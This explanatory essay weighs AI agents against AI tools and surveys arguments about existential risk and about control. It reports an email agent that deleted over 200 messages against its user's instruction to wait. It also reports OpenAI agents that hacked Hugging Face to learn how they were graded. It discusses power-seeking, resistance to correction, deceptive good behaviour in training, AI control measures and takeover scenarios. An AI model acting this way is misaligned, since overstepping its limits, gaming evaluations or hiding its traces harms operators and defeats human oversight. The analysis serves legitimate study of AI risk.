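# AI as a source of new goal-directed agents, and how the risks differ from those of AI as a tool

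## What separates an AI agent from an AI tool

An AI tool is a system that returns an answer, a prediction or a plan and leaves every action to a person. An AI agent is a system that has a goal, chooses its own steps towards it and carries them out. A program that translates a letter or flags a shadow on an X-ray is a tool. A driverless taxi is an agent, and so is a program that takes a request for a website, writes the code, runs it and repairs what fails. An agent's operator is the person or organisation it acts for, and its developer is the company or group that trained the model inside it.

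Some writers on AI risk argue that AI, unlike earlier technology, adds new actors to the world, namely systems that pursue goals, can be copied in huge numbers, and have values nobody fully knows. Others answer that AI will remain a tool, that developers can make it very powerful without making it an agent, or that they can build agents and keep them under control. These writers use "agent" and "goal" in several senses, so those who seem to contradict each other sometimes mean different things by the words.

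### One task done both ways

Suppose someone wants to clear an overfull inbox. A tool reads the messages and lists those it would delete. The owner checks the list, decides to keep a letter from the landlord, and deletes the rest. An agent given the same request and access to the mail account finds and deletes the messages itself, then reports when it has finished. The same model could judge every message the same way in both cases, but with the tool, the owner can catch a mistake before the letter is deleted.

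A case from February 2026 falls awkwardly between a tool and an agent. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". She wanted to use it as a tool, but it was able to delete emails without her approval, and only her instruction restrained it. The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her primary one it deleted more than 200 emails. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her post, with screenshots in which the agent runs a command to bin everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list, while Yue types messages asking what is going on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

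### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to its input. It cannot delete an email by itself. A second, ordinary program, which engineers call a harness, carries out actions based on the model's text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

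The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of the software functions the model may call, and a note on which folders and permissions it has. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a request to run a command, such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply is a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back, so the model's next choice can depend on the result of the last one. The loop stops when the model replies with a message instead of a command, which can be after hundreds of commands. That message may report that the work is complete or contain a question for the user.

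Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines the term in one sentence: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and "tools" here means the search engines, mail programs and command lines that a model can call, not "AI tools". Willison had earlier collected 211 definitions of "agent" from other people. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because in some products one model already sets goals for another.

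Memory in this design is mostly the prompt, which grows with every step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job approaches that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a process engineers call compaction. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the inbox deletion to compaction, which dropped the instruction to wait while the agent was working through a high volume of data. If that is right, the agent deleted the emails because its prompt no longer contained that instruction, and the episode is not evidence that it had a purpose opposed to Yue's.

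How much a person sees between steps is also a design choice. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent filing receipts from a business trip. When the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the company's policy before it tries again. Users of Anthropic's products can set each kind of action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked, so an agent might read a calendar without asking but need permission to send an invitation. If every action needs approval, the agent is close to being a tool, even though the underlying model is the same.

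### Degrees of goal-directedness, and three things called a goal

A system is goal-directed to the extent that it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) places a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner near the bottom of this scale. The larva swims towards light and finds a place to anchor but cannot plan, and the vacuum cleaner learns the layout of a room. Both differ from a grain of sand in a current, even where the path looks the same, because they use information and internal resources to bring about a result.

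There is less agreement on how agentic a system must be to count as an agent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, says that his field has for decades regarded all its systems as agents, some of them very simple. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets minimum requirements and grades only the systems that meet them. The choice of threshold is largely a matter of convenience, but the arguments about risk depend on how far along the scale a system lies, which is a question of fact.

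The word "goal" also causes confusion because it can mean at least three things. The first is the instruction an operator currently gives the system. The second is the behaviour that training rewarded. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more common. The third is a goal of the system's own, an aim that it pursues across situations and that nobody could infer from its current instructions. For an email agent, the instruction might be to clear the inbox, and training might have rewarded finishing tasks in ways that human raters liked. If the agent also kept working until every job was finished, in both email and programming, even when its instructions told it to stop, that would begin to look like an aim of its own.

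The AI researcher Richard Ngo stresses that a system's own aim can differ greatly from the behaviour it was rewarded for. Evolution shaped insects to sustain elaborate societies, yet no insect needs to aim at sustaining one. Similarly, suppose a developer rewards an AI system for each mathematics problem it solves, and the system never has a chance during training to acquire more computers. It would earn the same rewards whether it had learned to solve problems by thinking about them or by any means available.

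Alignment is the match between what an agent pursues and what a particular person or organisation intends, so an agent can be aligned with one party and not another. If an operator asks for a fraudulent email and the agent refuses because its developer trained it to, the agent is aligned with its developer but not, in this case, with its operator. Some writers use the term more broadly; Scientific American applies it to behaviour that conforms with human ethical norms.

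### Dennett's answer: whatever predicts the behaviour

What would show that a system has an aim of its own if that aim appears in neither its instructions nor its training record? The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached this question through a chess computer in *Intentional Systems* (1971). An opponent could try to predict the computer's moves from the physical stance, by tracing currents through the circuits, or from the design stance, by working through the program. Neither is practical against the best machines, even for the people who built them. The opponent can still predict moves by assuming that the machine has information about the board and is trying to win, then looking for its best move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose,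 and predicts that it will act accordingly.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) responds to the obvious objection that the intentional stance fits everything, even a lectern, which behaves just as it would if it wished to stay where it is. He argues that the stance adds nothing for a lectern, because everyone already knew what it would do, but that for people, animals and chess computers it yields predictions that no other practical method can. Ten years earlier, he had called the choice of stance pragmatic and declined to say that systems predictable in this way really have beliefs and desires. By 1981 he held the stronger view that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having them, and that although anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, its success or failure is an objective fact.

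On this view, a thermostat barely qualifies as an agent. If it were connected to a water tank instead, its "belief" that the room is cold would become a "belief" that the tank is low. As it gains abilities, such as seeing, knowing some geography and buying its own fuel, fewer such reinterpretations fit.

Dennett accepts that rival descriptions of a system's desires may predict its behaviour about equally well, and that there is then no fact about which is correct. This is a problem for AI because "it does what its operator wants" and "it does what earns approval" predict the same behaviour until a bad result would earn approval, and past behaviour cannot show which description will hold then. Dennett's method also starts from what the system ought to want. The rules of chess determine this for a chess computer, and natural selection determines it for an animal, but Ngo objects that nobody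 knows what a very large neural network ought to want.

### Ngo's answer: what goes on inside

Ngo looks at how a system thinks. He sets aside the definition of a goal as whatever quantity a system's behaviour maximises, because almost any behaviour maximises some quantity. He also doubts that a system must explicitly represent an objective to have a goal, because it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents.

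He instead lists six abilities. A goal-directed system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world (self-awareness). It considers many possible courses of action, including long ones (planning), and ranks them by their results (consequentialism). When choosing, it takes into account effects that are far away and far in the future (scale). Its parts work together to carry out the plan it ranks highest (coherence), and it changes that plan when circumstances change (flexibility).

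Each of these comes in degrees, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another. A model trained on text might represent the world very well without representing itself as part of it. Humans often fall short on coherence. Ngo also argues that these abilities do not come automatically with intelligence and that training has to select for them, which is one reason to think that a very capable system could lack them.

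He offers the list as a starting point. It does not say how to measure any of the six items or how to combine them, and because they concern internal workings, outward behaviour is only indirect evidence for them. The list also does not specify what a system aims at. A system could rank high on all six and have the goal of staying under human direction, so a high degree of agency does not by itself make a system dangerous. Whether present systems have aims of their own is a question of evidence that neither definition answers.

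### The parts of agency

For engineering purposes, a coarser division is more useful. An effective agent needs goals, an ability to act, awareness of its situation and a capacity to plan. These parts are often separate, which is easy to overlook because people have all four. A navigation app supplies the map and plans the route, while the driver chooses the destination and steers. The executor of a will plans and acts to carry out someone else's goals. Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal for "tool AI" describes a system that plans but does not act. Parts that are not agents on their own can also be combined into one, such as a written goal, a chatbot that plans and a short script that executes its plans.

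The table places five familiar cases on these dimensions.

| | Goals | Ability to act | Awareness of its situation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | None | Displays a number | None | None |
| Chess program | To win, always | Moves on a board | The position and nothing beyond it | Deep, within the game |
| Chatbot without software access | Whatever the current message requests | Text that a person may act on | Wide general knowledge, little about the user's circumstances | Writes plans but cannot test them |
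| Coding agent | The operator's task, which it splits into subgoals | Runs commands, edits files, uses online services | The files and results in its context window | Revises its plan after each result |
| Human employee | The employer's, and others of their own | Physical, social and legal | Rich, including their own place in the firm | From minutes to decades |

AI systems don't fall into a single ranking from tool to agent, because one system can be more autonomous than another but less capable in other ways. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (how far a system acts without direction from its operator), efficacy (how much it can change, and how consequential the setting is), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity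 and 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot with no means of acting online, is less autonomous but higher on everything else, with scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3 in the same order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software access, an early relative of today's coding agents, scores 3, 3, 4 and 3, and a Waymo driverless car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the grades by judgement and describe the efficacy scores as rough heuristics, and the models they graded are old. Their more lasting point is that a profile describes a whole system in its setting, so the same model can have a very different profile when someone gives it other software or uses it elsewhere. For example, a program that recommends trades and one that executes them may reason identically but have different profiles.

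The human employee differs from the other four mainly in the first column. Chai and Railton observe that the goals of current AI agents come mostly from outside, as when a passenger names a destination, and that the system is free to choose subgoals and steps. People also revise their final goals. Willison adds that an employee can take responsibility for a mistake. Employers tolerate their staff's private aims partly because they can guess what those aims are. Humans share a physiology and a course of development, so they can interpret one another by drawing on their own experience. Chai and Railton point out that people can't rely on this similarity when they try to work out an AI agent's internal states.

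## The case that AI adds new actors with their own goals

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, expects the world to gain a great many actors whose aims people cannot guess in the way they guess one another's. Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, argues that AI differs from earlier technologies by making useful thinking, or cognitive labour, cheap and plentiful, and by adding new actors to the world. She divides each change into two parts and thinks that any one of the four alone would probably not cause human extinction.

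### Grace's two changes

Cognitive labour includes nearly everything a person's brain does to get them something. In *Will AI end everything?*, an earlier talk on the same theme, Grace (2023) counts both the small adjustments that keep a walker upright and the wording of an email. She estimates the current supply at about 8 billion years of thinking per year, one for each person. That supply has always grown slowly. A larger population does more thinking but also needs more done for it, and tools that help people think still need a person to use them. Grace compares AI to the change from gathering wild plants to farming.

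She also asks who will control the new thinking. Everyone is born with one brain's worth. Most people sell much of it to an employer but keep some to follow politics, negotiate and look after their own interests. The head of a large company may indirectly control a million brains' worth. Ordinary people already struggle against professional political spin, and Grace worries that they will do much worse once those trying to manipulate them have vast amounts of thinking to draw on, which could happen with AI tools alone.

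In humans, thinking comes attached to someone who has goals and acts on them. Grace uses "guy" as a gender-neutral term for such a being, where others would say "agent". Tools supply thinking without a guy, but she expects companies to build AI guys anyway, because they are worth more than a set of tools that a person has to use. Until now, people could create strategically important guys only by having children. (Dogs are also guys in her sense, but they do so little thinking that they hardly affect humanity's position.) Migration can suddenly increase a single country's population, which has often caused great concern. AI guys, being software, could suddenly increase the world's population, which migration cannot do.

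These actors would also be unfamiliar. Earlier newcomers were human and had much in common with the people already there. Grace points out that nobody understands well how advanced AI minds will work or what they will value. It is therefore unclear what they would do if people could no longer take power away from them.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar image, a "country of geniuses in a data center". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that he thinks it may be the most serious national security threat in a century. His phrase combines both of Grace's changes, since geniuses supply thinking and a country has a population. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent and "not just another tool" (Marr, 2026, *When AI Becomes The New Immigrant*). His reasons, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation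 on AI and Humanity* (2026), are that AI can learn, decide and create independently. These abilities would make AI an unusual technology, but they do not by themselves explain why the result should be a catastrophe.

### Why the combination worries her

Grace thinks that a vast supply of cheap thinking would be "actively great" on its own, and that a more unequal distribution of it would be bad but not fatal. She does not separately explain why humanity would survive the new actors, but her account suggests some reasons. A huge number of new actors with little thinking available to them would be in a position like that of dogs, and their strange values would matter less because they would be too weak to act on them. The danger comes when the new actors have most of the new thinking and want a future that is bad for people, because they would then hold most of the world's capacity to plan,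 persuade and invent.

Her 2026 essay first describes the new actors' values as unknown, but its conclusion describes them as not favouring human flourishing. Unknown values may be good, so the argument needs a reason to expect bad ones fairly often.

In the 2023 talk, Grace estimated that 14% of cognitive labour would go to bad goals. She guessed that agents would do 28% of AI thinking, that they could spend half of it on their own goals, and that half of those goals would be bad. The agents' own thinking then contributes 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7% of the total. She also guessed that agents would gain control of 20% of the thinking done by tools, which contributes 0.72 × 0.2 × 0.5, or another 7%.

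Some cases are much worse than the 14% average. In 27% of the possible futures Grace modelled, bad goals received more thinking than good ones. She lowered her estimate of disaster by this route to about 18%, because agents with different bad goals would obstruct one another and because humans might still own the money and property. She said that she had made up the inputs, so the percentages deserve little weight, but the calculation is still useful. In her model, half of the thinking that goes to bad goals comes from tools that agents have taken over. Keeping most AI as tools would therefore not remove the risk if a minority of agents could take control of them. If there were no agents at all, the risks from agents and from the tools they take over would both disappear, leaving the danger from people who use the tools badly.

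### The second-species argument

The worry that AI could displace humanity as the dominant actor is older than Grace's essay. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell called it the gorilla problem, the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) calls it the second-species argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

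AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* gives a short version of this case ("x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss). It argues that humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities, so if another "species" appears with abilities superior to ours, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value. The argument's final premise is that AI will be that species.

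This version does not mention goals, but it depends on them. As AI Impacts itself observes, a calculator is better at sums than any human but does not dominate anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to the missing premise in 2015, when he asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not switched humanity off. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them, which only an agent does.

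Ngo makes agency an explicit premise. He thinks that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, that the systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that those goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will gain control of humanity's future. He is least confident that the systems will be agents with large-scale goals, but he regards motivation as essential because he attributes human success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence. He concedes that his reasoning about AI goals may be too anthropomorphic, though he finds it unclear how else to reason about generally intelligent systems.

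He also borrows an analogy from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people might doubt the message and doubt that the aliens were hostile, but they should still prepare. The analogy supports taking the possibility seriously, but it does not help estimate how likely a bad outcome is, and it leaves out that people are building the AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, raises this point about the comparison with apes, noting that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control many aspects of how they train AI.

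### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replaced the analogy with six claims about the period up to 2070. They concern AI systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, meaning they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, meaning this model is good enough to represent what they would achieve by gaining or keeping power over people.

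AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not plan agentically unless it chooses its words to advance some objective. But Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions could have all three properties. Such a system would look like a tool because a person would take every action, yet it might choose its answers for their effect on that person.

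His six claims, each of which assumes those before it, are these:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of more than $1 trillion in damage.
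5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

In April 2021, Carlsmith gave the first claim a probability of about 65% and the whole chain about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised the second figure to more than 10%.

Almost every step in the chain depends on AI systems being agents. He expects them to seek power because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that most final goals give an agent reason to seek survival, resources and power. A system without goals has no such reason. He accepts that many valuable tasks, such as translation and protein classification, do not seem to need planning or strategic awareness, and that systems with these properties may never matter much. In that case the argument fails at the claim about incentives, however capable AI becomes.

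In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that some of his earlier work had been too vague about when an agent would act on its reasons to seek power. Almost anyone could use more money, but few people rob their employers. He considers an employee who is thinking of hacking the company's payment system. Her choice depends on her chance of success, what the money would be worth to her, how bad it would be to get caught, her scruples about theft and how content she is with her job. As a simple inequality, she goes ahead if

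p × S + (1 − p) × F − C > N

Here p is her chance of success, S the value of succeeding, F the value of failing, C how much she minds violating her scruples, and N the value of carrying on as before. With invented values of 100 for S, −50 for F, 5 for C and 10 for N, she needs a chance of success above 43%. If she had no scruples and failing did her no harm, so that C and F were both 0, she would need only a chance above 10%.

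It is unclear which of these cases an AI agent would resemble. Its developer can try to give it scruples and can limit its abilities. Carlsmith thinks much of the earlier literature skipped this comparison because it assumed a single superintelligent system that could easily take over the world in many different ways. Such a system would run little risk of failure and could probably find a way that its scruples allowed. He thinks the case for expecting a bid for power is much less clear for less dominant agents.

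### AI Impacts' three steps, and arguments that need no agents

A third argument, shorter than Carlsmith's, is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, which Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024. It assumes that people will eventually build AI at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks, and that nobody will make a special effort to reduce the danger. The argument then has three steps.

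- Some of these systems will be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is commercially valuable and because training may produce it unintentionally.
- The outcomes they prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. Nobody has a description of human goals to give them or a reliable way of giving them any particular goal. Harmful goals, such as increasing one company's revenue at any cost to society, are easy to find and may be profitable for a time.
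- The systems will get their way, either rapidly through superior technology and strategy or gradually by accumulating resources.

Of the older arguments, this one is closest to Grace's 2026 version because it treats AI agents as a population. Even if every developer could choose its systems' goals, different developers would choose different ones, and competition would affect which systems spread. The safest systems might not be the cheapest. AI Impacts calls the argument suggestive but not watertight. One of its doubts about the first step is that customers may want AI that is only mildly goal-directed, while the argument depends on AI that pursues its goals zealously. Horses, for example, pursue goals and people have found them very useful, but a horse that pursued one goal with total dedication would probably be worth less.

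Some other arguments for existential risk do not require agents. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the possibility that AI tools will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands. Another argument is that people who agree about what is good in today's world might, with far more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic, though AI Impacts objects that this applies to anything that empowers people. Both belong with the first half of Grace's argument, about cheap thinking and who controls it, and both would still apply if AI were always a tool.

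### How harm from a tool differs from harm from an agent

The table compares the two kinds of risk. In the right-hand column, "possibly" marks entries that depend on an agent's goals conflicting with those of the people around it.

| | AI tool | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm? | The user, or nobody | The operator, nobody, or possibly the agent |
| What happens when nobody is watching? | No new action, though people may still rely on an earlier mistake | The agent carries on |
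| Does it resist correction? | No, though its users or owners may | Possibly, if correction would frustrate its goal |
| Do defences face an adversary? | Only a human one | Possibly the agent too |
| Who is to blame? | Usually the user or the developer | Harder to settle, since neither may have chosen the harmful step |

Carlsmith uses nuclear contamination to illustrate the rows on correction and adversaries. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it "isn't trying to not get cleaned up". Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to agents because they replicate, but they do not study the people fighting them or make plans. A system that does not seek power may cause great harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not try to stop people from noticing and fixing the problem. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how such a failure would grow into an existential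 catastrophe.

An agent can differ from a tool in some respects and not in others. Summer Yue's email agent kept deleting messages while she ran to her computer, but this does not show it was resisting correction.

Defenders can also face an intelligent adversary when AI is only a tool, because a person is using it. A hacking group with excellent software can study a bank's defences and change its methods. But its members have to direct the software, so their number and attention limit how much they can do at once, and the police can arrest them. An AI agent pursuing the same goal by itself would not be limited by the number or attention of human operators, and nobody knows what would deter it.

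Blame gives people a reason to be careful. If a trader follows a tool's bad recommendation, the trader made the decision. If an agent breaks the law while carrying out a lawful request, the operator may never have wanted that step, and the developer may never have known of the request. Courts could still hold either of them liable, much as they can hold an owner liable for harm done by a dog. Liability would encourage both to take precautions, but it would influence the agent's choices only if the agent cared about the consequences.

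### The corporation objection

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tested the older argument by rewriting it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that society would choose. They can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. The same reasoning therefore implies that corporations will bring about something as bad as extinction, but the problems they cause are ones people can mostly keep under control, and many people broadly favour their existence.

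One answer is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. Carlsmith adds that human abilities constrain a corporation and human values guide it, which would not be true of a corporation without humans. Corporations may also be too unintelligent or incoherent to be as dangerous as AI. Grace replied in 2022 that any such difference needs to be part of the argument, which otherwise applies equally to corporations. Her 2026 version includes such a difference, because one of its four parts is that the new actors are unfamiliar.

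The objection is weaker against that version but still has some force, because societies can live for centuries with powerful actors whose goals are imperfect, provided that people inside and outside them can push back. AI could erode that protection within corporations too. A company that gave its accounts, legal work and management to AI agents would no longer employ the people who might have refused to carry out harmful decisions.

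### Elephants, empires and small differences in values

Against the second-species argument, AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not rule them. Intelligence does not seem to bring overwhelming power among people either. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and she notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She attributes human power mainly to knowledge that people share and accumulate. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the famously brilliant John von Neumann.

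These examples are evidence against the fear that one system somewhat cleverer than a human would quickly overpower everyone. They are much weaker evidence against the same fear about a large population of agents that can read most of what people have written and share what they learn. Grace's own guess is that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call the advantage of numbers "supernumerosity" in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*. Software is easy to copy, so there could be many capable agents, and they could gain substantial collective power if they cooperated.

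The objection is still partly right, because AI agents may lack access to the usual sources of power. People hold power partly through property, votes, jobs and legal rights, while an AI system's owners collect the income from its work. Agents without these things would start at a serious disadvantage, however clever or numerous they were. But Bales and colleagues point out that people might choose to give them power because they are useful, for example by letting them control an army's drones.

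Another objection is that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out. AI Impacts notes that most colonised countries eventually regained independence. This is a good reason not to assume that unequal power always leads to extinction. It is less reassuring about the loss of control, which is what Ngo fears, because colonised peoples often lost control for generations. Strong countries also have reasons for restraint that AI agents might lack. They trade with weaker countries and depend on those countries' workers, and their own citizens may object to atrocities because they see the victims as people like themselves.

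Finally, an AI system's values might differ from human values without doing much harm. No two people want exactly the same things, but many would be content with a future shaped by someone else. Grace therefore pictures human values as a region rather than a point. If an AI system's values fell within that region, its control of the future would be no worse in expectation than control by some other human. The surrounding region, which is probably larger, contains values that society can keep in check through incentives, as it does with those of many selfish people.

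Grace also thinks that training could bring AI systems close enough to human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that human value is fragile. For example, a future designed without regard for boredom might repeat one otherwise perfect moment forever. Grace replies that someone listing human values from memory might well forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose, and a system that learned values from examples might be similarly reliable.

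Even compatible values can lead to conflict over resources, though. In her 2023 talk, Grace imagined Alice and Bob planning a party. Alice wants as many cupcakes as possible and Bob wants very good music. These goals are compatible, but they have only $200 to spend on both. How often AI agents would face this kind of conflict depends on how much they want, and many goals are short-term or modest.

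The comparison with faces also has a weakness. Anyone can check a generated face by looking at it, but the same good behaviour can fit different values, as with Dennett's rival descriptions. A system might behave well in training only because it understood that doing so would keep it running. Grace called this an important argument that she did not understand very well. If the argument is right, more training examples would not necessarily help, because such a system would pass every test it recognised as a test.

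## The case that AI remains a tool in human hands

Tests may fail to reveal an AI system's values, but that would matter less if people could stop the system from doing much harm whatever it valued. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label allows for enormous change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

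They use "tool" for anything that stays under human control, including agents that act by themselves, such as the driverless taxi, one of their success stories. They therefore disagree with Grace mostly about whether people will lose control of AI agents, and much less about whether companies will build them. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies are among the institutions more likely to hand power to machines.

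### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace, they attribute human power more to accumulated knowledge and technology than to intelligence, and they see AI as an addition to that technology. They therefore compare AI systems with people who use AI, and they expect these people to keep up with AI systems at most real-world tasks. Chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly improve on the machine's moves. When a task requires superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people keep control of the overall system.

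In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people would lose control of AI in two steps. AI systems would gain power as they became more capable, and that power would then put them beyond human control. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they work on alignment, to make sure that a powerful system would not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising, but they think people can prevent AI systems from gaining that power by limiting what the systems are able to do in the world.

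The comparison with people who use AI is less reassuring if those people contribute little. A team that only approves its AI's decisions may be as capable as the AI, but it depends on the AI.

### Slow adoption

New AI methods take time to become products, and organisations take longer to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and jobs around it, and the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road could kill people.

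About 40% of US adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. This seems to contradict the claim that new technologies spread slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more to try and that the figures don't account for how many hours people spend using each.

Slow adoption supports their view that people can keep control of AI, because organisations can test a system on small matters before trusting it with large ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make important decisions. They also think that markets often punish carelessness. Among driverless-car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and took the lead, while Cruise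 lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media was an exception, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's algorithm.

Good behaviour in small tests does not guarantee good behaviour later, as Summer Yue found with her email agent. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. The objection is fair, because how fast a technology spreads depends largely on its buyers and does not show whether they can control it.

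### Control without perfect alignment

Developers could try to align a model and leave safety decisions to it, or have a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think both approaches have limited uses. A model often lacks the context to judge a request. If someone requests a persuasive email, for example, the model cannot distinguish marketing from phishing (tricking people into giving away information such as passwords). A person who has to approve everything tends to start approving actions without checking them, and a company that insists on real review may lose business to a less careful rival.

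Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a range of methods between these extremes, many of which engineers already use elsewhere. Under the principle of least privilege, a system has access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Designers can make actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. Other defences work outside the AI system. For example, a mail filter can block a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work.

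These methods are attractive because they can work even if nobody knows what an AI system values. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe, and call such a catastrophe the most speculative risk they discuss. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The 2% reflected imprecise measurements, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Research might similarly show that the risk from misaligned AI is zero, or that it is high, so calling it speculative is no reason to assume it is small.

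### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them in a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that such incidents exposed mistakes in their original essay. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

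They still think that control deserves priority, because known methods would have prevented the attack and further investment in control will probably achieve more than further investment in alignment. They also think the incidents support their expectation that problems would appear gradually, since the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm when the incidents became public.

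In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that controlling AI required no drastic policies or breakthroughs. They now say that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in better methods, and that technical and policy measures are urgently needed. The two positions are compatible, but the newer one makes human control depend on companies that, by Kapoor and Narayanan's account, had just failed to use methods they already had.

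### Large models as a social technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) bases its case on a description of large models as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, like writing, print and internet search. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgement of the workers who rated the model's outputs. Large models also resemble markets, in which a price condenses what many people know about a product and leaves out most of the detail.

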